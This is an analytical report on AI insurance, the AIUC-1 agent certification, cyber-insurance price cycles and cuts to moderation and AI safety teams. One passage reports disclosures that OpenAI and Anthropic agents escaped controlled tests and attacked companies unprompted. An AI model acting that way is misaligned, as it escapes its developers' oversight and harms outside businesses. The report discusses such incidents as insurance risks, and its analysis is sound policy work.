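Some of these payments would give a business a reason to keep good records. To show that an agent paid an invoice without a required approval, the business would need a rule requiring approval and an audit trail showing that nobody gave it. But Cowbell's announcement doesn't list any safeguards that a business must have to buy the policy, so it isn't clear how much safety work the policy would support.

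### What AIUC-1 requires

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) links insurance and safeguards most directly. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, who used to work at Anthropic, told Fortune (2025) that insurers can often make companies take certain steps to become certified. AIUC wrote those steps into AIUC-1, a standard it launched in 2025.

Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 covers a particular AI agent. The version published on 15 July 2026 has 51 active requirements. AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a response to global financial regulators, reproduces them.

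| Area | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Resist prompt injection |
| Safety | 12 | Keep the agent to its permitted subjects |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict the tools an agent can use |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs and plan for failures |
| Society | 2 | Prevent cyberattacks and the development of weapons of mass destruction |

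AIUC lists several AIUC-1 requirements as optional, including a system that flags high-risk answers for human review and one that lets users pause or stop an agent. A buyer who cares about either has to check whether the seller chose it.

AIUC gives the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. To meet the standard, a company would do roughly the following:

1. It restricts the agent to approved tools and limits how many payments it can make or how much it can pay.
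2. It logs each time the agent uses a tool.
3. It may also require an employee to approve sensitive payments, though AIUC treats this as a supplement.
4. An outside tester tries to make the agent exceed its authority.
5. The company fixes the problems and the tester tries again.

This goes well beyond a policy document. An insurer could use the results to estimate how often the agent would lose a customer's money.

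The requirement to prevent catastrophic misuse is the weakest part of the standard when it comes to wider AI safety. Under its main control, the developer of the underlying model supplies results from its own tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. AIUC suggests monitoring users for signs of weapons development but doesn't make that the main control. A company can therefore meet the requirement with the developer's evidence, and AIUC sets no minimum score for the model.

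Even so, this requirement could protect some of a developer's safety work. If companies that build agents needed these results to get certified, a developer that stopped testing for weapons risks could lose them as customers. But this demand would protect only the cheapest tests that AIUC accepts.

### Testing, revision and the first certificates

A company usually takes four to eight weeks to get certified, according to PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained*. It first chooses the agent, tools and data that the certificate will cover, then gathers legal, operational and technical evidence. AIUC tests the agent, an outside auditor checks the company's controls, and AIUC reviews everything before issuing the certificate. BSI advertises the outside audit in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, and the British certification company LRQA also advertises it. Schellman was the first auditor that AIUC accredited.

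AIUC-1 requires outside tests of an AI agent at least every three months, whereas audits for ISO/IEC 42001 are yearly. The tests check for harmful answers, false answers, out-of-scope answers, unsafe tool use, vulnerability to attack and any other high risks the company identifies. Testing this often makes cuts to safety spending easier to detect, because a company that dismissed the staff who maintain its filters could fail a test within months.

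AIUC also revises the standard every quarter. In April 2026 it added or updated 14 requirements and 23 controls, according to CraftedTrust's *AIUC-1 Q2 2026*. Frequent revision suits a fast-changing technology, but two companies with the same certificate may have met different versions of the standard. AIUC recommends that banks record which version an assessor used.

In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which develops AI voices, announced an insurance policy for its voice agents. Customers use more than three million of these agents for work such as sales and scheduling. The policy covers data leaks, unauthorised advice and false answers that cause financial loss, according to TBPN Digest (2026). ElevenLabs says the agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories to qualify.

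That is about 417 tests per category. If an agent passed all 417, it could still plausibly fail about 7 in every 1,000 similar attempts. ElevenLabs says the tests confirmed that its agents were robust but doesn't say how many tests the agents failed. It also doesn't disclose the insurer, the coverage limit or the premium.

The announcement also doesn't show whether insurance led to any new safeguards. ElevenLabs describes tests before launch, software that can end an unsafe call, and monitoring of every call, but presents these as part of its existing approach. The best sign of an improvement concerns a customer's agent that answers questions about property. ElevenLabs says its engineers made that agent safer during the four-week certification process.

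There appears to be no public count of certified companies. LRQA names UiPath, Intercom and ElevenLabs as early adopters. Stan's *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (2026) reports that the coding company Lovable obtained a certificate in August, and describes the certificate as aimed at companies' procurement departments. ConductAtlas' *Cursor Security Practices* (2026) records that the coding tool Cursor added AIUC-1 to its list of certificates later that month. Cursor also listed ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, which suggests that sellers provide AIUC-1 in addition to the older certificates.

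These companies all sell AI products to other businesses, so they have an obvious reason to reassure buyers. None of the announcements shows that a customer refused to sign without AIUC-1 or AI insurance. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Zeltser says the clearest reason to get certified would be that buyers ask for it, but also recommends considering certification without such demand, as a way to build trust early.

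### One company writes the standard and arranges the cover

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated their debt and many ratings turned out to be too generous. AIUC has the same reason to be lenient as an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier, and being strict could also lose it insurance customers.

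The company seeking the certificate also chooses its auditor and decides which agent to submit. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define an AI agent, so a seller could certify a simple agent that answers questions and advertise the certificate while selling a riskier agent that makes payments. A careful buyer would ask which agent, tools and version the auditor examined, and ask for the latest quarterly results.

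AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused accidents. This is better protection than most certifiers can offer, but its strength depends on who pays the claims. AIUC says other insurers back its policies. Suppose AIUC earned $100,000 from certifying and insuring an agent that later caused a $5 million claim. If the other insurers paid the whole claim, AIUC would keep its $100,000. It would be worse off only if it had agreed to share the loss or if the insurers stopped working with it.

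Those insurers have a strong reason to watch AIUC closely, but with few claims so far, it could take them years to discover that the tests were too easy. AIUC could provide earlier evidence by publishing how many agents fail the tests and how often certified agents later cause losses.

In October 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' institute that governs SOC 2, joined AIUC in offering an AI assurance certification (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Oversight by an established professional body could make the audits more consistent, though accountants also earn their fees from the companies they audit.

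AIUC is open about its commercial interest. It told the financial regulators that certificates should never replace a bank's own judgement, and warned that relying on a few assurance providers could spread "correlated false confidence". This warning applies to AIUC itself, because if its tests missed a common fault, every buyer and insurer that relied on them would miss it too.

Investors are paying for much of AIUC's early growth. It announced $15 million in July 2025 from a group that included Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. Neely (2026) reports in *AIUC $40m* that it had raised $40 million by September 2026, but doesn't say whether that includes the earlier $15 million. If AIUC still depends on investors, a shortage of venture capital could threaten its quarterly tests even if buyers still wanted them.

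### What businesses say they would pay

The best-known evidence of demand is a survey commissioned by the Geneva Association, a group whose members are the chief executives of insurance companies. In February 2025 it polled 600 people involved in buying business insurance, 100 each in China, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. More than 90% saw a need for AI cover, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for insurance that included it.

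Jia and colleagues call this willingness to pay "surprisingly high" and advise caution. Respondents stated a percentage without having to buy anything. They all worked for organisations that already used generative AI and had bought insurance within three years, so the results don't describe all businesses.

Over 70% of respondents at companies with more than 50 employees would pay at least 10% extra, compared with fewer than 40% at the smallest companies. Cowbell plans to sell to small and medium businesses, some of which may find the price hard to justify. More than 60% of respondents at the larger companies believed that their policies already covered AI. Some were probably relying on silent cover that an exclusion could remove, and they may not buy a separate policy until they notice such an exclusion.

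No public total seems to exist for what businesses pay for AI insurance, so the survey can't be checked against actual premiums. A company that spends $200,000 a year on insurance would be offering an extra $20,000, but without published prices, nobody outside the market can tell whether that would buy useful cover. Deloitte predicted that AI insurance could bring in $4.7 billion worldwide by 2032. But in the same publication as the survey, Tomo Asaka of the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine described current demand for AI cover as limited.

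The survey also found that the companies keenest to buy insurance were those that used AI most often or had suffered severe failures. This points to a risk insurers call adverse selection, where the customers most likely to claim are also the most likely to want a policy.

Suppose 100 companies want cover. Ninety are careful and will claim $5,000 a year on average, while ten are careless and will claim $50,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart must charge everyone at least the average:

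Break-even premium = (90 × $5,000 + 10 × $50,000) ÷ 100 = $9,500

If careful companies will pay no more than $8,000, they won't buy. The insurer is left with the careless ones and has to charge $50,000. But if a $2,000 test shows which companies are careful, the insurer can charge them $7,000, including the cost of the test, and keep them as customers.

Insurers have a strong commercial reason to keep testing, because one that stopped to save money could lose its safest customers and attract the riskiest. But this incentive protects only work that helps predict claims, such as testing whether an agent leaks customer data, not long-horizon alignment research.

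### Whether the demand would last in a downturn

AI insurance is too new to have been through a recession, so the closest precedent is cyber insurance. A company could quickly drop a voluntary AI policy to save money. It would be more likely to keep the policy if large customers required it, but those requirements don't yet seem common.

Insurers might also relax their conditions to keep customers. If one insurer demanded quarterly tests and another offered similar cover after a short questionnaire, a company short of money would be tempted to choose the second. The stricter insurer could keep requiring tests only if they reduced claims enough for it to charge less. With so few claims, it may not yet be able to prove that the tests have this effect.

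Most of the money would go to insurers, brokers, auditors and testers. The developer of the underlying model gets none of the premium, but it benefits indirectly if insurance makes cautious businesses willing to use more AI, or if insurers favour agents built on safer models.

### Developers' own cover

Large developers need much higher coverage limits than the companies that build products on their models. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, 30 times the largest limit that AIUC advertises, to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of pirating about half a million books. AXA XL's policy for model developers excludes intentional or grossly negligent conduct, so an insurer might also have refused to pay on those grounds.

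Smaller policies are of little use to a company as large as Anthropic. A $50 million loss is about 0.1% of its annualised revenue in mid-2026, so it could pay that without insurance. It would want cover for losses of several billion dollars, but insurers are reluctant to offer high limits for a risk with so little history. Levine (2025) discusses the problem in a column titled *AI Insurance Is Expensive*.

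Saini reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed recent incidents in which their agents escaped controlled tests and attacked companies without instructions to do so. An insurer would want to know how often such incidents happen, whether the developer can stop them and how much damage the next one might cause. If the developer couldn't answer convincingly, the insurer could refuse cover or set a low limit.

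If insurers could offer developers cover worth billions, they could demand better safeguards in return. At present they can't easily make such demands of the companies whose models carry the largest risks. A developer that pays for its own accidents still has a reason to prevent them, but no underwriter checks its work or can cancel its policy.

### Catastrophic and correlated losses

Insurance works best when customers have accidents at different times, so that premiums from those without claims cover the losses of the others. AI can undermine this because thousands of companies may use the same model. Lyons gives the example of a faulty AI camera on a production line, which could approve an entire batch of defective goods before anyone noticed. A fault in a widely used model could cause similar failures at many companies on the same day.

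Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies with a limit of $1 million, and each has a 1% chance of a full claim in a given year. The expected cost is $10 million whether or not the accidents are connected, but the worst years are very different:

| | Separate accidents | One fault that affects every customer |
|---|---|---|
| Typical year | About 10 claims, costing $10m | No claims |
| Bad year | About 20 claims, costing $20m | 1,000 claims, costing $1bn |
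| Money the insurer must have available | A little over $20m | $1bn |

An insurer that collected $12 million a year in premiums could pay for separate accidents but not for a fault in one AI model that affected many customers at once. It could limit its losses by selling fewer policies to users of the same model, lowering its coverage limits or excluding such faults. All three would leave businesses without cover for some or all of their losses from such a fault.

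The policy limit also weakens the insurer's interest in preventing catastrophes. Under a $50 million policy, the insurer pays the same for an accident that causes $50 million of damage as for one that causes $50 billion. It would pay for a safeguard that prevented both, but it would gain nothing from one that reduced the damage from $50 billion to $1 billion, even though that would save everyone else $49 billion.

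Levine points out that if AI wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to sue. Smaller catastrophes pose a similar problem, because victims can't collect more than the developer and its insurers can pay. A private insurer bases its premium on the claims it expects to pay, so harm it won't have to pay for doesn't affect the premium or give it a reason to demand better safeguards.

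## Cyber insurance and security budgets when money was short

Cybersecurity is the closest precedent for AI assurance. Businesses have paid for security controls for decades, and insurers, auditors and customers ask for evidence that the controls work. Cyber insurance, which covers losses such as ransom payments, lost business and lawsuits over stolen data, has been through nearly a full price cycle since 2020.

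### Ransomware and the price rises of 2020–2022

In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a company's files and demand money to unlock them. A surge of claims in 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise, according to Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*. The usual measure of the damage to insurers is the loss ratio:

Loss ratio = claims and related legal costs ÷ premiums

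In 2021, US cyber insurers needed 65.5% of their premiums for claims, before paying staff, brokers and other costs.

| Year | US premiums | Change | Policies | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $6.54bn | +61% | 3.75m | 65.5% |
| 2022 | $9.69bn | +48% | 3.91m | 44.6% |
| 2023 | $9.84bn | +2% | 4.37m | 41.6% |
| 2024 | $9.14bn | −7% | 4.37m | 48.7% |
| 2025 | $9.46bn | +3.5% | 5.84m | 53% |

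The premiums and policy counts up to 2024 come from the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) by the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators. The rating agency AM Best calculated the loss ratios for 2021 to 2023, which Leader's Edge (2026) reported. The later figures come from Hinton (2026), *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows*. The premiums include those of foreign insurers, but the policy counts cover only American insurers.

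The growth came from higher prices. In the last quarter of 2021, cyber insurance prices rose 130% in the United States and 92% in Britain, according to Marsh. American insurers had slightly fewer policies in force in 2022 than in 2020, but their average premium rose from about $685 to $1,857.

Most customers kept paying for cyber insurance, and the number of policies fell by only 7% in 2021. This is some evidence that buyers keep protection when it becomes expensive. But some of those customers may have received less cover, because many insurers were also trying to change their terms. A company that paid twice as much for insurance also had less left to spend on security.

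Insurers also began to refuse customers with weak security. According to Insurance Business' *Why this soft market could be the most dangerous yet for cyber*, they made these controls minimum requirements for cover:

- multi-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone
- software that looks for attacks on each computer
- encryption
- tight control of administrator accounts
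- a plan for responding to an attack.

Insurance Business says these demands improved security and lowered loss ratios. According to *US Cyber-Insurance Market Saw Dramatic Premium Growth in 2022*, AM Best attributes the 2022 recovery to higher prices, tighter underwriting and fewer ransomware attacks.

Data from the broker Aon make it possible to estimate how much each contributed. For policies that cover only cyber risks, the premium per policy rose 45% in 2022 and the frequency of claims fell 12%, according to ProgramBusiness' *US Cyber Loss Ratios Returned to 2019 Levels in 2022*. AM Best put the loss ratio on such policies at about 66% in 2021. If the average claim stayed the same size, the ratio in 2022 should have been:

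- With higher premiums alone: 66% ÷ 1.45 ≈ 46%
- With fewer claims alone: 66% × 0.88 ≈ 58%
- With both: 66% × 0.88 ÷ 1.45 ≈ 40%

The actual ratio was 43%, so higher prices probably account for most of the fall in the ratio. The new controls may explain part of the fall in claims, but the lull in attacks also explains part of it.

### Falling prices since 2023

High prices attracted new insurers, and brokers used the competition to negotiate lower prices and wider cover. Leader's Edge reports that premium increases slowed from 15% in the last quarter of 2022 to 3.6% in the second quarter of 2023. Since the second quarter of 2024, premiums have fallen by an average of at least 1.5% a quarter.

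Prices fell further in other countries. The underwriter DUAL says international cyber rates have dropped 43% since late 2023 (Araullo, *Cyber market approaching critical turning point in 2026, DUAL warns*). DUAL sells cyber insurance and would benefit from higher prices, but Marsh's index also shows that global cyber prices fell for the 13th quarter in a row in the third quarter of 2026, while US prices stopped falling (Hemenway, 2026, *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization*).

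Insurers kept cutting prices after losses began to rise. American insurers received 56,323 cyber claims in 2025, 20% more than in 2024. Reinsurance News reports that AM Best's Christopher Graham contrasted this with the ransomware surge, when higher losses immediately raised prices. Claims Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) reports that AM Best considers 2025 premiums basically flat, despite the recorded growth, because the insurer Beazley had moved existing business from an offshore company to the United States.

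People in the industry disagree about whether insurers also relaxed their conditions. In Insurance Post's *Cyber competition must not weaken underwriting discipline*, Ian Summerfield of Pen Underwriting wrote that multi-factor login was no longer a requirement "in some quarters". Insurance Business quotes the opposite view, that controls have not regressed but are failing to keep up with attackers who use AI. According to Infosecurity's *The State of Cyber Insurance 2025*, buyers had to provide more evidence of their security in 2025 even as premiums softened. The broker Lockton also reports closer questioning about controls in its July 2026 update, *Carriers showing more discipline even as competition continues*.

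None of them counts how many insurers require each control. Summerfield's company also competes with the less strict insurers he criticises. Most likely, some insurers dropped requirements to win customers while most of the market kept them. A company that had already installed multi-factor login would save little by removing it, so it might keep it even after its insurer stopped requiring it.

### Whether insurance makes companies more secure

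Hopes for cyber insurance were once very high. In 2001 the security expert Bruce Schneier predicted that insurers would give discounts to companies that chose safer software. Woods and Moore tested such predictions in *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?* by interviewing nine underwriters in the Lloyd's market and reviewing earlier research. One study they reviewed examined 235 documents that insurers had filed with US regulators. It found that 45% of the pricing formulas ignored a customer's security and that application forms asked for only very basic technical information.

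Premium discounts gave companies little reason to buy security controls, because most controls cost far more than they save in premiums. The underwriters also priced a customer's security as a whole, without a separate discount for each control. Woods and Moore liken insurers offering these discounts to cinemas trying to get people to attend university by selling student tickets. Falling premiums weaken the incentive further. If a $100,000 premium drops by 43%, a 10% discount shrinks from $10,000 to $5,700, while the control costs as much as before.

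Insurers also rarely made cover depend on basic precautions such as installing security updates. Brokers sent customers to the insurers with the easiest application process, so insurers that asked hard questions lost business. Brokers also usually earn a percentage of the premium, so they gain more by negotiating wider cover than by finding a cheaper policy with stricter conditions.

Insurers were more useful after an attack. All nine underwriters said that services such as legal advice and investigation reduced losses. An insurer can see these savings in its own claims, but it can't easily see attacks that security controls prevented.

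The payment card industry avoided the problem of lenient competitors by writing one security standard for every merchant and threatening to cut off those who ignored it. Woods and Moore warn that insurers who did the same would probably break competition law. The card standard also has a weakness. After a large theft, investigators almost always find that the merchant had broken the rules.

Woods and Moore conclude that cyber insurance "appears to be a weak form of governance at present". Schneier quotes that conclusion in *On Cybersecurity Insurance* and recommends their paper.

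Much of this evidence dates from before the surge in ransomware. Woods has since become more hopeful, arguing in *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance* that the market rewarded insurers for low prices and low standards for two decades, until ransomware created an opportunity for insurers that could price risk accurately and push customers towards better security. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers with helping to make multi-factor login standard and suggests they could do something similar for AI. Regulators and software companies were also promoting multi-factor login, so its spread can't be credited to insurers alone.

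Schwarcz and Wolff remain unconvinced. They say most insurers still set prices by a company's revenue and industry, and rely on questionnaires that miss badly installed controls. A company can truthfully say it uses multi-factor login even if it forgot to turn it on for some old accounts. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Schwarcz and another law professor, Kenneth Abraham, had already argued that scholars overestimate how much insurers do to prevent losses. Competition is one reason to agree, since an insurer that pays to find out which controls work can't easily keep the answer from its competitors, and a customer it has made safer can switch to one of them the next year.

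Research on claims suggests that some controls work. In 2023, Marsh McLennan, the parent company of the insurance broker Marsh, compared clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their claims. Companies that had hardened their systems, for example by switching off features they didn't need, were less than a fifth as likely to have an incident. Companies that used multi-factor login were roughly 30% less likely to have one, but only if it protected all remote access, administrator accounts and critical data. Companies that harden their systems probably have other good security practices too, so these figures may exaggerate the effect of each control.

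Fewer incidents don't always mean smaller losses. Hinton cites claims data from the insurer Chubb for companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. The frequency of claims fell from 15 to 10 per 100 policies, but the average claim doubled from $2.2 million to $4.4 million:

- Before: 15 × $2.2m = $33m per 100 policies
- After: 10 × $4.4m = $44m per 100 policies

The hopeful and sceptical accounts are easier to reconcile if insurers' influence depends on the price cycle. In 2021 customers had few alternatives, so an insurer could insist on multi-factor login. By 2024 a customer who disliked that condition could look elsewhere. Insurers therefore demanded the most after heavy losses, when cover was scarce, and a recession alone wouldn't have the same effect.

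### Security budgets in two slowdowns

The insurance cycle shows how companies reacted to a threat and a higher price, but not what they did when their own budgets shrank. The recession of 2008 and 2009 is a better test of that. Worldwide IT spending fell by about 5% in 2009, according to Gartner. That year, Gartner forecast that security software sales would still grow by about 8%, less than half the previous year's growth. The forecast covered only software, so it doesn't show whether companies laid off security staff.

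Security budgets slowed again after 2022. The research company IANS and the recruitment firm Artico Search survey security chiefs every year and report the average growth in their budgets:

| Year | Average growth in security budgets |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 17% |
| 2023 | 6% |
| 2024 | 8% |
| 2025 | 4% |

Although the average security budget grew in 2023, more than a third of security chiefs had a flat or smaller one. After inflation, even 4% growth leaves little money for new work.

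In 2025 security also lost ground to other technology. Its share of IT budgets fell from 11.9% to 10.9%. A company that matched both averages would have increased its IT budget much faster than its security budget:

Growth in IT budget = 1.04 × 11.9 ÷ 10.9 − 1 ≈ 14%

Companies therefore protected security budgets well in 2009 and less well in 2025, when they had money but preferred to spend it on other technology. A developer's safety team could face the same problem in a good year if managers gave most of the new money to chips and product development.

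### SOC 2 reports and the rest of the budget

Some security spending is easier to defend than the rest because a customer asks for proof of it. The usual proof in the United States is a SOC 2 report. A software company that wants one goes through roughly these steps:

1. It describes its system and chooses what the report will cover. Security is compulsory, while availability, confidentiality, privacy and accurate processing are optional.
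2. It lists its controls, such as removing an employee's access on the day they leave.
3. For a Type 1 report, an outside accountant checks on one date whether the controls are well designed.
4. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over several months, for example by picking 25 former employees and checking when each lost access.
5. The accountant writes a report that lists any failures, and the company shows it to customers.

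Customers usually want a recent report, so the company pays for a new audit every year. Customers learn more from a Type 2 report than from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate because the report describes the tests and the failures. But the company still chooses many of its own controls and pays the accountant.

Budget surveys usually divide spending by what companies buy, such as staff, software and training, rather than by who required it, so they can't show directly whether companies protect the spending that customers, insurers and auditors demand. A category such as training can also include required spending, since an auditor may ask for proof that employees had security training.

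A hypothetical company shows what would happen if managers did protect it. Suppose the company spends $2 million a year on security. Contracts, insurance and audits require $1.2 million of this, and the remaining $800,000 pays for research, advanced training and looking for new kinds of attack. If managers cut the budget by 10% and leave the required part alone:

Cut to other work = $200,000 ÷ $800,000 = 25%

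In that case, customer demand has protected more than half of the budget, which makes the cut to everything else two and a half times as deep. The same could happen at a developer that had to keep its audit logs and certificates while cutting its total safety spending. Long-horizon alignment research would be the easiest part to cut, because no contract requires it.

### Where the comparison with AI holds and fails

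AI insurers have far less loss data than cyber insurers, who received more than 50,000 claims in the United States last year and still struggle to set prices. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that most known AI failures come to light through voluntary public reports, and companies have good reasons to hide the others. Many AI failures are accidents, which should be easier to predict than attacks by criminals who adapt to each new defence. But a new model may fail differently from the old one, so past accidents quickly become a poor guide to future ones.

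Cyber insurers could also demand a short list of established controls, while AI insurers don't yet have one that is as well tested. Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that sells evidence to underwriters, studied 357 public reports of AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026. No standard cyber control would have helped in 329 of them, according to *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026). Multi-factor login, for example, can confirm who is using an AI system but can't detect a legal citation that the system invented.

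Kenneally's count shows that insurers can't simply reuse their cyber questionnaires. She tested only cyber controls, so other measures might have prevented some of the incidents. For example, a lawyer who looked up the citation would have found the mistake. AIUC-1 is an attempt to list controls for AI agents, but insurers don't yet have years of claims to show which ones reduce losses.

More than 60 US insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions, according to *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* (Phillips, 2026). Similarly, almost half of the cyber policies in the study of regulatory filings excluded losses from extortion or ransom. If AI insurance develops as cyber insurance did, insurers may demand strict controls only after a run of expensive claims.

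The comparison between cyber and AI insurance works best for losses that hit many customers at once. Three companies hold over 60% of the world's cloud infrastructure, according to Hinton, and each had a significant outage in 2025. AI is similarly concentrated in a few models, so Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to limit how much AI cover they sell, as they did with cyber cover.

A company has less reason to prevent losses that fall on other people, unless those people can sue. When a cyberattack stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover in 2025, an event that S&P Global says changed the cyber insurance market, the carmaker's own business suffered. A company in that position wants better security whether or not an insurer asks for it. But if a business's AI system wrongly rejects job applicants, or someone uses a model to attack a stranger, the victims are outside the company and may never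 learn that AI was involved.

Cyber insurance also offers little precedent for funding security work at the companies that make the underlying technology. Insurers required customers to protect their own computers but didn't require Microsoft to spend more on securing Windows, even though a single flaw in it could affect thousands of policyholders. An insurer that covers a hospital's AI can likewise ask the hospital to keep logs and have staff review the AI's answers, but the hospital would pay for that work itself.

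## Cuts to content moderation and AI safety teams

Managers at technology companies can cut safety work, and those at social media companies did so before those at AI developers. Social media companies get nearly all their revenue from advertisers, many of whom don't want their brands to appear beside hate speech or violence, a concern known as brand safety. For years this gave the companies a commercial reason to pay for content moderation, which means finding and removing posts that break their rules.

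### Moderation staff in the layoffs of 2022 and 2023

Online advertising slowed in 2022, and Meta's annual revenue fell for the first time. Meta cut about 21,000 jobs in two rounds, in November 2022 and March 2023. Most of the jobs were unrelated to moderation, but CNBC found that more than 100 were in trust, integrity and responsibility, and reported that Meta had dropped a fact-checking tool after months of work. In March 2023 Microsoft dismissed the last members, about seven people, of a team that helped its designers apply the company's AI principles. Microsoft said it had added people elsewhere to work on responsible AI.

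The deepest cuts came at Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in October 2022 and later renamed X. Within about a week Musk dismissed roughly half of its 7,500 employees. The head of trust and safety said that the first round took only about 15% of that department, so moderation was at first safer than most other work. X later gave Australia's online safety regulator these worldwide figures:

| Trust and safety staff | October 2022 | May 2023 | Change |
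|---|---|---|---|
| All staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Moderators employed by X | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Moderators employed by contractors | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |

X kept most of the contractors who review posts but dismissed most of the engineers who build the tools for detecting harmful ones. Advertisers would soon notice if nobody removed the posts that users reported, but would take longer to notice that the detection tools were falling behind.

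### What the cuts cost X

Twitter earned about $4.5 billion from advertising in 2021, 89% of its revenue. In July 2023 Musk said advertising revenue had fallen by about half. That November, IBM, Apple, Disney and others stopped advertising on X after Musk endorsed an antisemitic post and the campaign group Media Matters published examples of ads beside pro-Nazi posts. Musk responded publicly, "Don't advertise." Bloomberg reported that X expected about $2.5 billion from advertising in 2023.

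A rough calculation suggests that the staff cuts could easily have lost X more than they saved. Suppose each of the 1,213 lost jobs had cost $100,000 a year, and X made a 50% margin on its advertising:

- Saving = 1,213 × $100,000 ≈ $121m a year
- Lost profit = ($4.5bn − $2.5bn) × 50% = $1bn a year

The cuts would have cost more than they saved if they caused even an eighth of the fall in advertising. Nobody knows what share they caused, because advertisers were also reacting to Musk's posts, to the sale of verification badges that let people impersonate brands, and to a weak advertising market.

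Customer pressure cost X money but didn't bring the staff back. The commercial floor describes what a company would do to maximise profit, but Musk controlled X and could accept the loss. Anthropic also risked revenue in its dispute with the Pentagon, but it did so to keep safeguards. In January 2024, X announced that it would hire 100 moderators in Texas, days before its chief executive testified to the US Senate about child safety. The timing suggests that X was responding to pressure from politicians rather than advertisers.

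### Why advertisers lost influence

Pressure from advertisers has sometimes led platforms to moderate more. In March 2017 AT&T, Johnson & Johnson and other large companies stopped advertising on YouTube after The Times of London found their ads on extremist videos. Google gave advertisers more control over where their ads ran, and in December it promised to have more than 10,000 people working on harmful content in 2018. The complaint was specific, the advertisers could check whether Google had fixed it, and Google wanted them to resume spending.

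A broader protest in 2020 had much less effect. More than 1,000 companies stopped advertising on Facebook in July over its handling of hate speech, but its third-quarter revenue still rose 22% from a year earlier. Facebook's 100 largest advertisers supplied only 16% of its revenue in the second quarter. Most of the rest came from millions of smaller businesses, and for many of them Facebook was the cheapest way to find customers. Twitter depended more on large brands, which could move their budgets elsewhere without losing many sales.

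Advertisers also lost their main way of acting together. In 2019 the World Federation of Advertisers created the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), which wrote common definitions of harmful content and a minimum standard that content should meet to carry advertising. In July 2024 a Republican-led committee of the US House of Representatives accused GARM of organising illegal boycotts. X sued the federation and several of its members in August, about a month after announcing that it had rejoined GARM. The federation denied breaking competition law but closed GARM within days, saying the case would drain its limited resources.

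Woods and Moore had warned that cyber insurers would face the same legal problem if they agreed on one security standard. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission made joint action by advertisers even riskier. It let the advertising group Omnicom buy its competitor Interpublic on condition that the merged company didn't steer clients' money away from publishers because of their political views, though clients could still choose to avoid those publishers themselves.

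Pressure from advertisers had weakened by January 2025, when Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, relaxed its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender, and limited automated enforcement mainly to illegal content and severe violations. Its finance chief told investors that month that the changes had not noticeably affected advertisers' spending. Meta's revenue rose 22% in 2025, to about $201 billion.

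Advertisers may have had little reason to object. Meta reported that mistaken removals in the United States fell by about half in early 2025 from the previous quarter. Violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to about 0.09%, a large proportional increase but one that few advertisers would notice. Meta also kept the tools that let advertisers avoid appearing beside such posts. These tools protect the brand but leave the post up, so they don't help anyone harassed in it.

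Advertising spending on X has partly recovered too. In March 2025 the research company eMarketer forecast that X's advertising revenue would grow by 16.5% that year, to $2.26 billion, about half of what Twitter earned in 2021. Its analyst thought that some companies were buying advertisements to avoid legal trouble with X, which would mean that the platform was now putting pressure on its advertisers instead of the reverse.

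AI developers' business customers are in a stronger position than advertisers in one respect, because the product's mistakes can harm them directly. An advertiser can avoid a harmful post without changing the platform, but a bank suffers when its AI model misreads a payment dispute. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, notes that Anthropic earns its money from metered use and subscriptions and sells no advertising. Still, neither advertisers nor business customers have much reason to pay for protecting strangers.

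### OpenAI's safety teams since 2024

OpenAI has repeatedly closed or merged teams that worked on safety or on its mission:

| Team | Work | What happened | OpenAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling future AI systems more capable than people | Closed in May 2024, less than a year after its launch | Researchers would work more closely with the rest of the company |
| AGI Readiness | Advising on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for very capable AI | Closed in October 2024, when its leader left | It supported the leader's wish to do policy research outside the industry |
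| Model Behavior | Shaping how models respond, including their tendency to flatter users | Merged into a larger training team in 2025 | The work belonged closer to the development of its main models |
| Mission Alignment | Explaining the company's mission to staff and the public | Closed in February 2026, with its six or seven members reassigned | Routine reorganisation |

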